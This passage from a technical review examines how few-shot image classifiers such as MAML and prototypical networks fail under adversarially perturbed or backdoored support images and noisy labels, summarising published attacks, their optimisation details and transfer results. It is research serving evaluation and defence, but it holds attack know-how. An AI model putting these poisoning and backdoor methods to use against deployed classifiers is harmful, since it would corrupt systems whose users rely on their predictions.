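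Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego (September 2026), in *Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?*, use the word for training on any separate set of classes, including what most papers call meta-training. They criticise the usual benchmarks for taking the training and test classes from the same dataset, even though the classes don't overlap. A user with five pictures of a rare disease will seldom have thousands of labelled pictures of similar diseases to train on. The paper's experiments cover matching, prototypical and relation networks, but not MAML, on eight datasets of photographs, handwriting, music notation and medical scans.

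Training on other classes from the same dataset raised accuracy by an average of 33.4 points over training only on the support set, while training on a different dataset raised it by 23.8 points. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues call the difference of 9.7 points an optimistic bias in standard tests. But the bias was only 2.0 points on miniImageNet and 3.0 on the similar CIFAR-FS. Their figure for training on a different dataset is an average over all available sources, including poor matches, and accuracy was 11.2 points higher with the best source than with the worst. They also resized all images to 40 × 40 pixels and trained for only 4,000 episodes, so their results are weak evidence of how large the bias is for fully trained networks.

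We can make a second estimate from Chen and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 on CUB. The table compares 5-shot accuracy on CUB after training on other CUB birds and after training on miniImageNet.

| | Trained on CUB | Trained on miniImageNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 83.5% | 51.3% | 32.1 |
| Relation network | 84.1% | 57.7% | 26.3 |
| Prototypical network | 86.6% | 62.0% | 24.6 |
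| Fine-tuning, linear head | 82.9% | 65.6% | 17.3 |

The advantage of training on similar classes is much larger here than on miniImageNet, and the simplest method loses the least accuracy. When Chen and colleagues let MAML take 100 gradient steps on each support set instead of a few, its accuracy after the change of dataset improved markedly. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on the support set added 7.7 points on average after training on another dataset, compared with 1.4 points after training on the same one.

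Both results suggest that the support set matters more when the backbone doesn't fit the task, so corrupting the support set is probably more harmful in that case. A robustness study that trains and tests only on miniImageNet may therefore underestimate the damage in a real application. Adding one test on a different dataset would help to check this.

### Where the three methods stand in 2026

No single method now leads on the older benchmarks, and *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again* (2023) notes that the best methods differ a lot between benchmarks. The three baselines are still commonly used for comparison, as in Yadav's paper, which also measures accuracy when part of an image is masked or shifted.

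Of the three, the prototypical network has the clearest continuing use. Yadav's own design changes how the network computes an embedding but still assigns each query to the nearest class average. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) classified defects in screw fastening from about 2,300 torque recordings in *Few-Shot Learning for Industrial Time Series*. On 3-way 10-shot tasks, a prototypical network with a lightweight backbone reached a weighted F1 score of 0.944 (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of defects found, and 1 is perfect). Prototypical networks beat MAML on all three backbones tested. The study used real process data but does not report on a system in daily use, and it concerns time series instead of images.

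Classification by class averages also suits large pre-trained models. One example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to place images and their captions close together in a shared embedding space. An adapter can leave CLIP unchanged, average the support embeddings of each class and assign a query to the nearest average. It can also blend the average c_k with the embedding t_k of the class's name:

m_k = λ c_k + (1 − λ) t_k

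If one of K support embeddings moves by d, their mean moves by d/K, but the blend moves by only λd/K. An attacker who can alter only support images can't change t_k, so a smaller λ limits the damage but also makes less use of the examples. The section on making predictions withstand a corrupted support set covers adapters with proven guarantees. CLIP's accuracy on miniImageNet isn't comparable with that of the three baselines, because CLIP's training images almost certainly included everyday objects like those in the test classes.

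These recent papers use MAML and relation networks mainly as reference points, so prototypical networks are the most relevant to current use for someone building a detector. MAML's nested training is still used beyond the original algorithm, since *ABO-Med* also relies on bilevel optimisation, the general form of an inner loop inside an outer one. MAML and relation networks are still worth testing, because testing them shows whether the detector depends on class averages.

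### Reporting checklist

A study of corrupted support sets that compares these classifiers should state:

- the backbone, its number of weights and the image size for each method, with at least one backbone that all methods share;
- every dataset used for training, including any that produced the starting weights, and whether its classes or images overlap with the test;
- the number of classes, shots and queries per episode, in training and in testing;
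- the maximum training length, the rule for choosing the final state and whether MAML is first-order;
- the number of inner steps MAML takes at test time;
- the number of test episodes, whether all methods share them, and the confidence interval;
- the number of separate training runs and the spread between them;
- the source of the batch statistics and the composition of each query batch;
- clean accuracy next to every attacked result, with plain fine-tuning as an additional comparison.

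## Testing the baselines with adversarially perturbed support images

Three groups have measured how much accuracy few-shot classifiers lose when an attacker who knows the model makes small changes to the support images. Xu and colleagues attacked MAML and prototypical networks, Tan and colleagues attacked prototypical and relation networks, and Oldewage and colleagues published numbers only for a descendant of the prototypical network. No group tested all three baselines, so these results can't be used to rank them by robustness. They do show that each baseline can fail badly, and that much of the damage depends on the attacker knowing the exact model.

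### An attack on MAML that needs no queries

Xu and colleagues' attacker has no queries and uses the clean images of the support set S in their place. The attacker looks for an altered support set S′ that maximises

Σ L(f(x, g(S′)), y), summed over the clean support examples (x, y) in S

At most k images in S′ may differ from their originals, and no pixel value may change by more than ε. The clean originals are imperfect substitutes for queries. The original of an altered image works much like a query, because the classifier hasn't trained on it. But when only one image has been altered, the classifier has just fitted the other 24 originals, unlike queries.

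The attacker also has to choose which pictures to alter. Trying every possible set of 10 out of 25 would take about 3.3 million optimisations. Xu and colleagues instead alter each picture alone, keep the most damaging one, find the best second picture to add to it, and so on. Choosing ten pictures this way takes 205 optimisations of 100 steps each. The results therefore apply to well-chosen pictures, and altering random ones would probably do less harm.

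The table gives MAML's accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, with a four-layer backbone and ε = 8/255.

| Support images altered, out of 25 | 1 inner step | 5 inner steps | 10 inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
| 1 | 48.2% | 55.6% | 56.6% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 44.6% | 51.2% |
| 5 | 25.6% | 33.0% | 40.6% |
| 10 | 16.2% | 20.4% | 22.8% |
| 10, with random noise | 62.2% | 64.1% | 65.4% |
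| None, but with random starting values | 23.4% | 23.4% | 27.5% |

Altering a single support image lowers accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points. Altering ten brings it close to the 20% expected by chance. This is lower than the same network achieves when it adapts to clean images from random starting values, so the attack has removed all the benefit of meta-training.

Xu and colleagues attacked only tasks on which MAML's clean accuracy was above 55%, because they saw no point in attacking tasks on which it had already failed. The first row is therefore two to five points higher than their average over all tasks. This selection doesn't explain the drop, since random noise lowered accuracy on the selected tasks by only about one point. Each figure is an average over 100 tasks, so differences of one or two points mean little.

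With five perturbed support images, MAML's accuracy rises from 25.6% with one inner step to 40.6% with ten, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more steps make MAML more robust. But the attack also becomes harder to optimise, because the gradient has to pass through ten inner steps instead of one while the attacker still makes only 100 updates. A longer attack on the ten-step version would help to show whether MAML is more robust or the attack is less well optimised.

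Omniglot tasks were more robust, even though Xu and colleagues allowed changes of up to 30% of the pixel range. Altering one picture lowered accuracy by less than three points. Altering ten lowered it from above 99% to between 61% and 64%, still higher than the 47% to 54% obtained with random starting values. The number of inner steps made little difference here.

### Making one class fail

Xu and colleagues also tried to make MAML fail on a single target class. They measured the loss only on that class's clean support images. They altered images from only one class, either the target class itself (a direct attack) or another class (an influence attack).

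When the direct attack altered all five pictures of the target class, MAML classified only about 10% of that class's queries correctly. Influence attacks also lowered accuracy on the target class, most clearly when MAML took one inner step. With five or ten steps, direct attacks were stronger. The effect of influence attacks is consistent with how MAML updates its head, since each support picture changes the weights of every class.

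Prototypical networks behaved differently. On Omniglot, direct attacks damaged them badly, but influence attacks had hardly any effect. This fits their classification rule, under which an altered image can move only its own class's prototype. Xu and colleagues chart the Omniglot results and report a similar pattern on miniImageNet without giving numbers.

This difference matters for a detector that identifies the suspicious class. In a prototypical network, the class whose queries are misclassified is probably the one with the altered images, but in MAML the altered images may be in a class that the model still classifies well.

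### Supports that fail in any task

Xu and colleagues optimised each attack for one particular task. Tan and colleagues asked for more: five altered pictures of one class should make that class fail whichever other classes appear in the task. Their attacker keeps the five support images x of the target class fixed and searches for a perturbation δ that maximises

E[ L(f(x*, g({x + δ} ∪ S_other)), y*) ]

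S_other is the support set of the other four classes, x* and y* are the queries and their labels, and E is the average over random tasks. At every step, the attacker redraws S_other and all the queries, including those of the target class.

This takes far more data than Xu and colleagues' attack. The victim may have only five pictures of the target class, but the attacker needs a larger labelled collection of that class and of many others. Such pictures are easy to find for a common object, but for a rare disease the attacker would face the same shortage as the victim.

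Tan and colleagues tested a relation network, a prototypical network and the Cross-Attention Network on 10 test classes from miniImageNet and 25 from CUB, with 50 sets of perturbations for each class. They then used the perturbations in new tasks in two ways.

The first test reused the same five altered pictures as supports, with new classes and new queries. The attack success rate was very high for all three classifiers, and it stayed high when Tan and colleagues reduced the perturbation bound from 12/255 to 6/255 and 3/255. An attacker who gets these five pictures into a task can therefore make the classifier fail on their class without knowing the rest of the task.

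In the second test, Tan and colleagues added the stored perturbations to five new pictures of the same class. The success rate was lower, varied more and fell further when the bound was smaller. In an earlier version of the study, they noted that some classes still failed often. The attacker had not optimised the perturbations for new pictures, so this test doesn't show the best such an attack could do. Drawing new supports of the target class at every step would probably produce perturbations that work better on new pictures.

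Tan and colleagues report all these success rates as bar charts. The success rate counts every misclassified query of the target class, including those that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, so the bars also need a baseline. Judging by the clean accuracies in the previous section, this baseline error rate is between 11% and 34%, depending on the classifier and the dataset. A success rate of 34% against the prototypical network on miniImageNet would mean that the attack had no effect. The baseline matters little for rates near 100%, but it matters for the weaker results with new supports and for comparisons between classifiers, which already differ in backbone and image size.

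The altered pictures still resemble one another in the network's embedding space. Tan and colleagues used four altered pictures as supports and the fifth as a query. On miniImageNet, the prototypical network assigned the fifth to its class in 99.9% of cases, compared with 67.9% for clean pictures. The attack seems to move all five pictures to one place, away from the real queries. Averaging cannot reduce a shift common to all the pictures, and an outlier check would miss it. The effect was much weaker in the relation network, where the share rose only from 69.7% to 73.6%. The section on detecting an adversarial support set before it is used discusses this pattern further.

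The attack was clearly less successful when it altered one support image instead of five, both with the same supports and with new ones. Tan and colleagues tested this only on the Cross-Attention Network. They expect the relation network to behave similarly, which is plausible because their version of it also averages the supports. But this still needs testing, because the relation module may react strongly to a small shift.

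### A step larger than the bound

Tan and colleagues' strongest PGD attack has a perturbation bound of 12/255, or about 0.047, and a step size of 0.05. If both refer to pixels scaled from 0 to 1, as the notation suggests, a single step exceeds the largest permitted change. The projection still enforces the bound, but the search is very coarse.

A pixel value at the upper edge of the permitted range has changed by +0.047. One downward step of 0.05 takes this change to −0.003, and a second takes it to −0.053, which the projection sets back to −0.047. Once a value has reached an edge, its change can therefore only be ±0.047 or ±0.003. With the weaker bounds of 6/255 and 3/255, a step of 0.05 is longer than the whole permitted range, so if Tan and colleagues kept the same step size there, every step ended at one of the two edges.

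Xu and colleagues used steps of 1/40 of the bound on miniImageNet, and Oldewage and colleagues used steps of about 1/33 in their main test. Tan and colleagues state that finding the best attack settings was not their main aim, but their results show that even a coarse search finds supports that make a class fail. A finer search could find more damaging supports, so the success rates are a lower limit on what an attacker can achieve within the bound.

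The coarse step also limits what their experiments can prove about detection, because a detector that filters the images may remove a coarse pattern more easily than a finely adjusted one. Anyone who tests a detector on this attack should repeat the test with a much smaller step.

### Optimising against real queries

Oldewage and colleagues' attacker does hold labelled queries from the task. Their attack, adversarial support poisoning, solves

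maximise L(f(x*, g(x + δ, y)), y*) over δ, with no pixel change larger than ε

Here x and y are the support images and their labels, and x* and y* are the attacker's queries, called the seed queries. The attack starts from random changes within the bound. Each step updates all the altered images together so that the changes can complement each other, an effect Oldewage and colleagues call collusion. They then measure accuracy on up to 50 other query sets that share no images with the seed queries.

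The swap attack serves as a comparison. It uses ordinary adversarial images, each of which only has to fool a classifier that has already adapted to clean support images. The optimisation does not account for the images' combined effect or for how the classifier learns. The attack takes much less computation because it needs no gradient through the adaptation.

The attack targeted Simple CNAPs, which, like a prototypical network, assigns each query to the nearest class average. Simple CNAPs also has a second network that processes the whole support set and produces a scale ζ and a shift β for the backbone's features. FiLM layers use these to turn a feature map v into ζv + β. Each support image can therefore affect a prediction through its class average and through the features of every other image, including the queries. In a plain prototypical network with fixed batch statistics, a support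 image affects predictions only through its class average.

The tasks came from Meta-Dataset, a benchmark that combines many image collections and varies the number of classes and shots. The table shows accuracy on six of the ten collections tested when the attacker changes 20% of the shots in every class by at most 5% of the pixel range. A support set can have up to 500 images, so the attacker can change up to 100 of them.

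| | Clean | Joint attack, seed queries | Joint attack, unseen queries | Swap attack, unseen queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| CUB birds | 71.4% | 1.8% | 8.9% | 50.6% |
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Quick Draw (sketches) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 41.3% | 57.7% |
| MNIST (digits) | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

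On Aircraft, the joint attack lowers accuracy on unseen queries by 71 points, from 78.5%, while the swap attack lowers it by 13. The joint attack also lowers accuracy more than the swap attack on each of the other nine datasets. Accuracy is always higher on unseen queries than on the seed queries the attacker holds, by 13 points on ImageNet, so the attack partly overfits to the seed queries. Accuracy falls least on digits and sketches, much as it did on Omniglot under Xu and colleagues' attack.

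It is less clear how far these numbers apply to the baselines, because Oldewage and colleagues state that attacks on MAML and plain prototypical networks had similar outcomes but give no figures. A year earlier, *Attacking Few-Shot Classifiers with Adversarial Support Poisoning* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2021) reported significant losses of accuracy for various few-shot classifiers.

The closest published numbers for a prototypical network come from a test in which Oldewage and colleagues switched off the FiLM layers, leaving a fixed ResNet-18 that classifies images using class averages. On ImageNet tasks, with perturbations limited to 10% of the pixel range, the joint attack lowered accuracy from 54.1% to 16.0%, while the swap attack lowered it only to 50.9%. So a joint attack can be very damaging even when the model relies on class averages alone. Oldewage and colleagues don't state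 what share of the support images they perturbed in this test, which makes the results hard to compare with those in the table.

The same test shows that the optimisation doesn't always find the best attack. With a bound of 30%, the joint attack lowered accuracy from 52.1% on clean images to 20.1%. The 30% bound permits every change that the 10% bound does, so its best attack must be at least as damaging, but the optimisation did not find that attack.

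### Moving the attack to another backbone

Oldewage and colleagues call the attacker's substitute model the surrogate and the real model the target. Ordinary adversarial images often fool both models. The researchers expected their joint attack to transfer at least as well, because it exploits the way the classifier learns, which is the same in both.

They prepared attacks on Simple CNAPs with a ResNet-18 backbone (A), then tested them on two target models using CIFAR-100 tasks. The first target used the same backbone with the FiLM layers turned off. The second used another ResNet-18 (B), trained on the same data under similar conditions, also without FiLM layers. The perturbation bound was 30% of the pixel range, six times as large as in the main test.

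| Target | Supports altered | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone A with FiLM (the surrogate) | Half | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| Backbone A without FiLM | Half | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Backbone B without FiLM | Half | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Backbone B without FiLM | All | 39.1% | 10.2% | 9.0% |

When half the support images are altered, the joint attack lowers accuracy by 51 points on the surrogate but only 11 on the model with backbone B. The swap attack lowers accuracy on that model by 10 points. With confidence intervals of about two points, this difference is too small to show that the joint attack is stronger there, although it had a large advantage in the main test.

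Switching off the FiLM layers restores much of the lost accuracy even though the backbone stays the same, so a large part of the damage to the surrogate must have depended on those layers. MAML, prototypical networks and relation networks don't have them. Clean images in the support set also keep the target's predictions stable, whereas both attacks transfer well when the attacker alters every support image.

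On ImageNet tasks, the swap attack reduced accuracy by over twice as much as the joint attack, though it takes less computation. Oldewage and colleagues perturbed the images using backbone A without FiLM, with a bound of 10%, and tested them on backbone B. The joint attack lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 41.8%, and the swap attack lowered it to 35.7%, with intervals of less than one point.

### Why the joint attack transfers badly

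Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations. The two models may place images so differently in embedding space that their class boundaries don't match, or the attack may overfit to the surrogate and to the clean images in the support set. They tried a remedy for each. The table shows backbone B's accuracy on CIFAR-100 with the same 30% bound.

| Remedy | Supports altered | Clean | Joint attack | Swap attack |
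|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Half | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| Labels from the target | Half | 43.9% | 19.2% | 21.4% |
| Changing clean supports | Half | 41.3% | 30.0% | 31.0% |
| Changing clean supports | A fifth | 55.1% | 51.7% | 48.4% |
| Random removal of FiLM layers | Half | 38.3% | 26.5% | 30.5% |

The first remedy addresses the mismatch. The attacker uses the target model to classify the support images and gives the surrogate the resulting labels, including the wrong ones. This brings the surrogate's class boundaries closer to the target's. It is the only remedy that clearly helped, raising the joint attack's damage from 11 to 25 points, but it helped the swap attack almost as much. The remaining difference between the two attacks is only about two points. Oldewage and colleagues call it insignificant, although the two confidence intervals do not quite overlap.

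The other remedies address overfitting. Swapping the clean support images during optimisation should keep the perturbed images from depending on particular clean ones, but it brought no improvement. Randomly switching off individual FiLM layers, to keep the attack from depending on them, increased the joint attack's damage by less than one point. In a separate test on ImageNet, Oldewage and colleagues ran an ordinary attack for half of the optimisation, then continued from its result with the joint attack. The resulting attack transferred no better and in some cases worse.

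Overfitting is still a possible cause, since the remedies that failed may each have been too weak. But the relabelling worked, which suggests that the mismatch between the models is a large part of the problem.

The running example shows how a mismatch can undo collusion. In the prototypical network, the query at 2.5 changed from A to B when one of A's supports moved by −12, which moved A's prototype from 1 to −3. Moving three supports by −4 each has the same effect. Suppose another backbone turns the same pixel changes into moves of −4, +4 and −4. Each support still moves by the same distance, but the moves partly cancel, so A's prototype moves only to −0.33 and the query stays in A.

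An ordinary adversarial image doesn't depend on such coordination. The swap attack changes each picture of A until the classifier assigns it to B, and vice versa. If the second backbone responds to the same features, every picture still moves towards the other class, regardless of the other pictures in the set. This is a plausible reason why the simpler attack remains competitive after transfer, though Oldewage and colleagues didn't measure how individual embeddings move in the target model.

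### From white-box tests to deployed systems

A successful white-box attack shows that someone with the model's weights could find a damaging support set, but an outsider without the weights may not be able to.

Oldewage and colleagues conclude that their joint attack cannot be used in practice because it transfers poorly. Their results support a milder conclusion for a model whose weights are secret. When a fifth of the support images were altered, accuracy on backbone B fell by three points under the joint attack and seven under the swap attack, even though the bound permits large changes. Accuracy fell by about 25 points when half the support images were altered and the attacker could request labels from the target model. A service that classifies any image a user submits gives attackers this kind of access.

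Many systems use a backbone whose weights anyone can download. If such a system assigns queries to the nearest class average without further training, all of its learned parameters are public. An attacker then has white-box access to everything except the victim's other support images, which Tan and colleagues' attack doesn't require. A privately trained MAML model or relation network is less exposed, because the attacker also needs the meta-trained starting values or the relation module.

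Testing an attack only on the surrogate can also underestimate its effect. In the ImageNet test with the 10% bound, the swap attack lowered accuracy by only 3 points on the surrogate, but by 10 on backbone B and 17 on backbone A with its FiLM layers.

A deployed system may compress or resize an uploaded image before classifying it, which can disturb a finely adjusted perturbation. Attackers who know these steps can include them when optimising the perturbation, so a test should apply the same steps as the real system and assume that the attacker knows them.

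The three groups ran these tests between 2020 and 2022 on backbones no deeper than a ResNet-18, so a system built on a large pretrained encoder needs its own measurements. A useful first test would run the joint attack and the swap attack on all three baselines with one shared backbone, then apply the same altered images to a second backbone. For the single-class attack, the test should report accuracy on the target class before and after altering one to five of that class's support images.

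## Testing for backdoors planted through the support set

A few-shot classifier with a backdoor assigns queries that contain a particular pattern, the trigger, to a target class that the attacker chose in advance. The attacks in the previous section lower accuracy, so a user with some labelled queries might notice them. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) explains that a backdoored classifier has to behave normally on all inputs without the trigger to stay undetected.

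A test for backdoors therefore needs two numbers. Benign accuracy is the poisoned classifier's accuracy on clean queries. The attack success rate is the share of queries with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the target class. (Tan and colleagues' success rate involved no trigger and counted any wrong label.)

*Backdoor poisoning attacks against few-shot classifiers based on meta-learning* (Kato, Takahashi and Suzuki, 2023) showed that a backdoor planted after meta-training works against MAML. *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared eight attacks and also tested prototypical networks.

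### What the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues assume that the backbone is clean, because developers can train it on trusted public data. The attack begins when the victim cannot collect enough trusted support images and takes some from a risky source. The attacker knows which few-shot method the victim uses and has the same pre-trained model. In the main tests, the attacker changes every support image by at most 8/255 per pixel value and leaves the labels correct. Later, the attacker must also be able to put the trigger on a query, where it appears as a visible square covering about 4% of the picture.

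Control over all 25 support images is a strong assumption if the victim collects pictures from several places, but it is more realistic if one party supplies the whole set. Liu and colleagues also mention a protective use, in which the owner of a small dataset, who does control every image, adds a backdoor to check later whether someone trained a classifier on the data without permission.

### Why older backdoors do poorly with few examples

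Most backdoor attacks were designed for large training sets. BadNet, for example, puts a pattern on some pictures from other classes and relabels them as the target class. Blended and Refool also use wrong labels, but their patterns are less conspicuous (a faint overlay in Blended and a reflection in Refool). TUAP keeps the labels correct and puts a visible, optimised pattern on pictures of the target class.

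Liu and colleagues give two reasons why such attacks work poorly in 5-way 5-shot tasks. First, the backbone places images with these triggers close to clean ones. If few support images have the trigger, the classifier fits the clean features and doesn't learn the trigger. If many do, it learns the trigger but gets worse at labelling clean queries. Second, people can spot the attack, because a wolf labelled as a bowl is easy to notice among 25 images. Relabelling one image per class changes 20% of the support set, whereas attacks on ordinary classifiers usually change less than 10% of a far larger training set.

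Xu and colleagues argued that having few examples makes poisoning easier. This can be true even if backdoors are hard to plant through the support set. A few bad pictures are enough to spoil a classifier, but for a backdoor to work, the classifier must learn both the real classes and the trigger from the same few pictures.

The table shows attack success rate / benign accuracy on 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks for five of the eight attacks. All three classifiers use a ResNet-12. The first is the fine-tuned classifier with a cosine head described in the section on training the baselines.

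| | Labels correct | Fine-tuning, cosine head | MAML | Prototypical network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | Yes | 19.2% / 71.4% | 18.1% / 65.2% | 17.3% / 69.9% |
| BadNet | No | 36.2% / 64.4% | 50.4% / 53.6% | 20.6% / 49.9% |
| Blended | No | 52.3% / 62.9% | 65.6% / 54.3% | 21.1% / 50.5% |
| Refool | No | 69.8% / 65.3% | 50.4% / 54.1% | 17.1% / 51.1% |
| TUAP | Yes | 34.8% / 64.9% | 77.1% / 58.6% | Not tested |
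| Liu and colleagues | Yes | 89.1% / 65.5% | 81.2% / 63.6% | 60.1% / 61.6% |

A success rate near 20% means that there is no backdoor. The clean classifiers score 17% to 19%, as expected if a fifth of the test queries belong to the target class. In that case, even if MAML labels all of those queries as the target class, it must also assign at least 76% of the other queries to that class to reach its success rate of 81.2%. For the prototypical network's 60.1%, the share is at least 50%. Reporting the success rate only for queries from other classes would make this calculation unnecessary.

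Older attacks plant no backdoor in the prototypical network, though they lower its accuracy by about 20 points. Against MAML, they do better than Liu and colleagues suggest in their summary. TUAP reaches a success rate of 77.1%, four points below Liu and colleagues' own attack, though it lowers benign accuracy by five points more. Its main drawback is the visible pattern in the support images, but this matters only if someone looks at them, so it wouldn't protect a service that accepts users' pictures automatically.

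### Separating the trigger from the clean features

Liu and colleagues' attack addresses both problems. The attacker chooses a trigger whose backbone features are far from those of clean images, then makes small changes to the support images, without adding the trigger to them, so that the model associates the trigger's features with the target class.

The attack lowers MAML's benign accuracy by 1.6 points and the prototypical network's by 8.3. A researcher who averages over hundreds of episodes would easily see the larger drop, but a user with a single task probably wouldn't, because clean accuracy varies about as much from one task to the next and the user has no clean version of the support set for comparison.

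The explanation based on features rests partly on a two-dimensional plot of embeddings, which can distort distances. An experiment with larger triggers is better evidence. As the trigger square grew, the success rate of Liu and colleagues' attack on the fine-tuned classifier rose from 36.6% to 99.1%, while BadNet's rose only from 33.3% to 37.8%. Making a pattern larger is therefore not enough unless the pattern also moves the features.

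To show how a backdoor can leave clean accuracy intact, we add a second number to each embedding in the running example. It is 0 for every clean image, and the trigger raises it by 10. Suppose the attacker wants class B images with the trigger to be labelled A, and shifts the second number to 2 for A's supports and to −2 for B's. A's prototype then moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2), and B's moves from (7, 0) to (7, −2).

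| Query from class B | Squared distance to A | Squared distance to B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, (7, 0), before the attack | 36 | 0 | B |
| With trigger, (7, 10), before the attack | 136 | 100 | B |
| Clean, (7, 0), after the attack | 40 | 4 | B |
| With trigger, (7, 10), after the attack | 100 | 144 | A |

The boundary for clean queries stays at 4, so no test on clean queries could detect this attack. If the trigger raised the second number by less than 4.5, the marked query would keep its correct label, so the trigger has to be far from the clean features. In a real network, the two kinds of features overlap, and the attack lowers accuracy somewhat.

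The attacker doesn't have to change the target class. With A's supports unchanged, the marked query has a squared distance of 136 to A and 144 to B, so it still gets label A. Liu and colleagues observed the same effect on the fine-tuned classifier. The success rate was 54.0% when they changed only the target class, 73.8% when they changed only the other four classes and 89.1% when they changed all five. Changing four classes alters 20 images instead of 5, which may account for some of the difference.

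### Do prototypical networks resist because they train nothing?

Liu and colleagues write that the attack's lower success against prototypical networks "could be attributed to" these models not training a network on the support set. None of their experiments isolates this conjecture. The running example shows that a backdoor doesn't require such training, because it only has to move the prototypes.

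The conjecture could plausibly explain a difference in degree. A head fitted over many gradient steps can give a large weight to any feature that separates the support examples, including a faint trace of the trigger. A prototypical network weights the same feature only by the difference between the class averages.

This explanation only partly fits the results for six further classifiers in the appendix of "Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?". DN4 and RENet, which also compare queries with support examples without training on those examples, had attack success rates of 60.6% and 68.2%. Three classifiers from the other groups were more vulnerable, at 79.3% to 87.3%. But SKD, which Liu and colleagues class as a fine-tuning method, had a rate of 60.4%, almost the same as the prototypical network. The classifiers also differ in how their backbones were trained, and some backbones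 may make it easier to find a trigger with distinctive features. A direct test would use the same backbone and poisoned support set throughout, and compare classifying by class averages with classifying by a trained head.

The comparison with older attacks is also incomplete. Liu and colleagues did not run TUAP and two other attacks on the prototypical network because these attacks need a classifier's output and, in their view, the network has no classifier. But the network does produce class probabilities with usable gradients, which both Xu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues used to attack it. The three omitted attacks may need some adaptation, but the missing results aren't evidence that the network resists them.

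Chen, Babakniya and colleagues (2022) provide indirect evidence in *Defending Against Poisoning Backdoor Attacks on Federated Meta-Learning*, which tests a defence against the federated attack described in the first section. Each user replaces the shared model's final decision with a comparison to their own support set, as in matching networks. On marked pictures that the attacker had not trained on, this reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 20% on miniImageNet and from 80% to 40% on photographs of celebrities. However, the users' support sets were clean, so the defence replaced a poisoned component with a trustworthy one. In Liu and colleagues' attack, the comparison would rely on a poisoned support set.

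### One shot and further training

Liu and colleagues ran their remaining tests mainly on the fine-tuned classifier with a cosine head, so the results may not carry over to the baselines. In 1-shot tasks, their attack succeeded 77.1% of the time, while the older attacks failed. With one image per class, BadNet has to use a class's only example for the trigger, leaving no clean one. The success rate of Liu and colleagues' attack rose with the number of shots and levelled off above 15.

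They also tested whether further training on clean images removes the backdoor. After ten passes over the original, unaltered support images, its success rate was still above 80%. With clean images from another dataset, the rate fell sharply at first but was 77.5% after ten passes. Random changes to brightness, contrast, saturation or hue lowered the rate by only about one percentage point.

The result on further training matters less for few-shot classifiers than for a large network. The backbone is clean in this threat model, so the backdoor exists only in the classifier adapted to the task. A victim who has clean support images can discard that classifier and adapt a new one within seconds. This wouldn't help against a backdoor planted during meta-training, as the federated attacks showed.

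### Other backbones and relation networks

When Liu and colleagues prepared the support set on one backbone and tested it on another, the success rate was about 20%, the same as without an attack. Preparing it on several backbones together raised the rate to just over 40%. Conventional backdoors don't have this problem, because models of any architecture learn the trigger when trained on the poisoned data. Oldewage and colleagues found similarly poor transfer for jointly optimised attacks that only lower accuracy.

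With four public CLIP image encoders, which an attacker can download, the attack had success rates between 81.8% and 99.9% and benign accuracies between 86.6% and 95.9%. Liu and colleagues list no clean accuracy for these encoders, so it is unknown how much the attack reduced accuracy. They do list it for tieredImageNet, where accuracy fell from 75.1% to 66.3% and the attack's success rate was 99.2%.

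They did not test relation networks. The RENet in their appendix is Relational Embedding Network, a later method with a similar name, so its 68.2% is not a result for relation networks. The relation module could weaken a backdoor by ignoring the trigger's features or strengthen it by giving them a high score, so the effect is hard to predict from the design.

### Later attacks and defences

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated Liu and colleagues' results on MAML or prototypical networks. Recent work has moved to prompt learning, which leaves a large image-text model unchanged and uses a few labelled images to tune extra parameters on its text side. *BAPLe++* (2026) studies backdoors planted in medical models through prompt learning.

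*SABRE-FL* (2025) covers prompt tuning shared among users, some of them malicious. Without a defence, the attack's success rate rose with the number of shots, much as it did for Liu and colleagues, and exceeded 85% at 16 shots on two of five datasets. A detector based on embeddings kept the rate below 5% at every number of shots without lowering clean accuracy. Because the detector guards against malicious participants in shared training, this result doesn't show that it could find altered images in a single support set.

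*Adapting Few-Shot Classification via In-Process Defense* (2024) defends few-shot classifiers against backdoors hidden in the pre-trained model. The defence derives a description of the task from the support set and uses that description to guide feature extraction, so that the trigger no longer matches the features it was meant to activate. Under Liu and colleagues' attack, the defence would derive this description from the poisoned images.

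## Testing with wrong labels and degraded images

Support sets can also contain accidental errors. An annotator confuses two species, a web search returns the wrong animal, or something blocks part of the view. Nobody optimises these errors to fool the classifier, so the damage depends on how many there are and, for wrong labels, on which classes are confused.

### How wrong labels move a class average

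Let m₁ and m₂ be the true centres of two classes in embedding space. If a share p of class 1's support images really show class 2, the expected prototype of class 1 is

c₁ = (1 − p)m₁ + p m₂

The prototype has moved a fraction p of the way towards class 2. If class 2's supports are clean, the boundary moves half as far, because it lies midway between the prototypes. The table uses the running example's centres, 1 for class A and 7 for class B.

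| Share of A's supports that show B | Expected prototype of A | Boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.4 | 3.4 | 5.2 |

At p = 0.4, the classifier assigns inputs between 4 and 5.2 to A, although they are nearer to B's true centre.

If each class contains the same share p of the other's images, both prototypes move inwards and the boundary stays at 4 on average. But the distance between the prototypes shrinks from 6 to 6(1 − 2p), which is 3.6 at p = 0.2 and 1.2 at p = 0.4. Small chance differences between the support images can then tilt the boundary or even put the prototypes in the wrong order.

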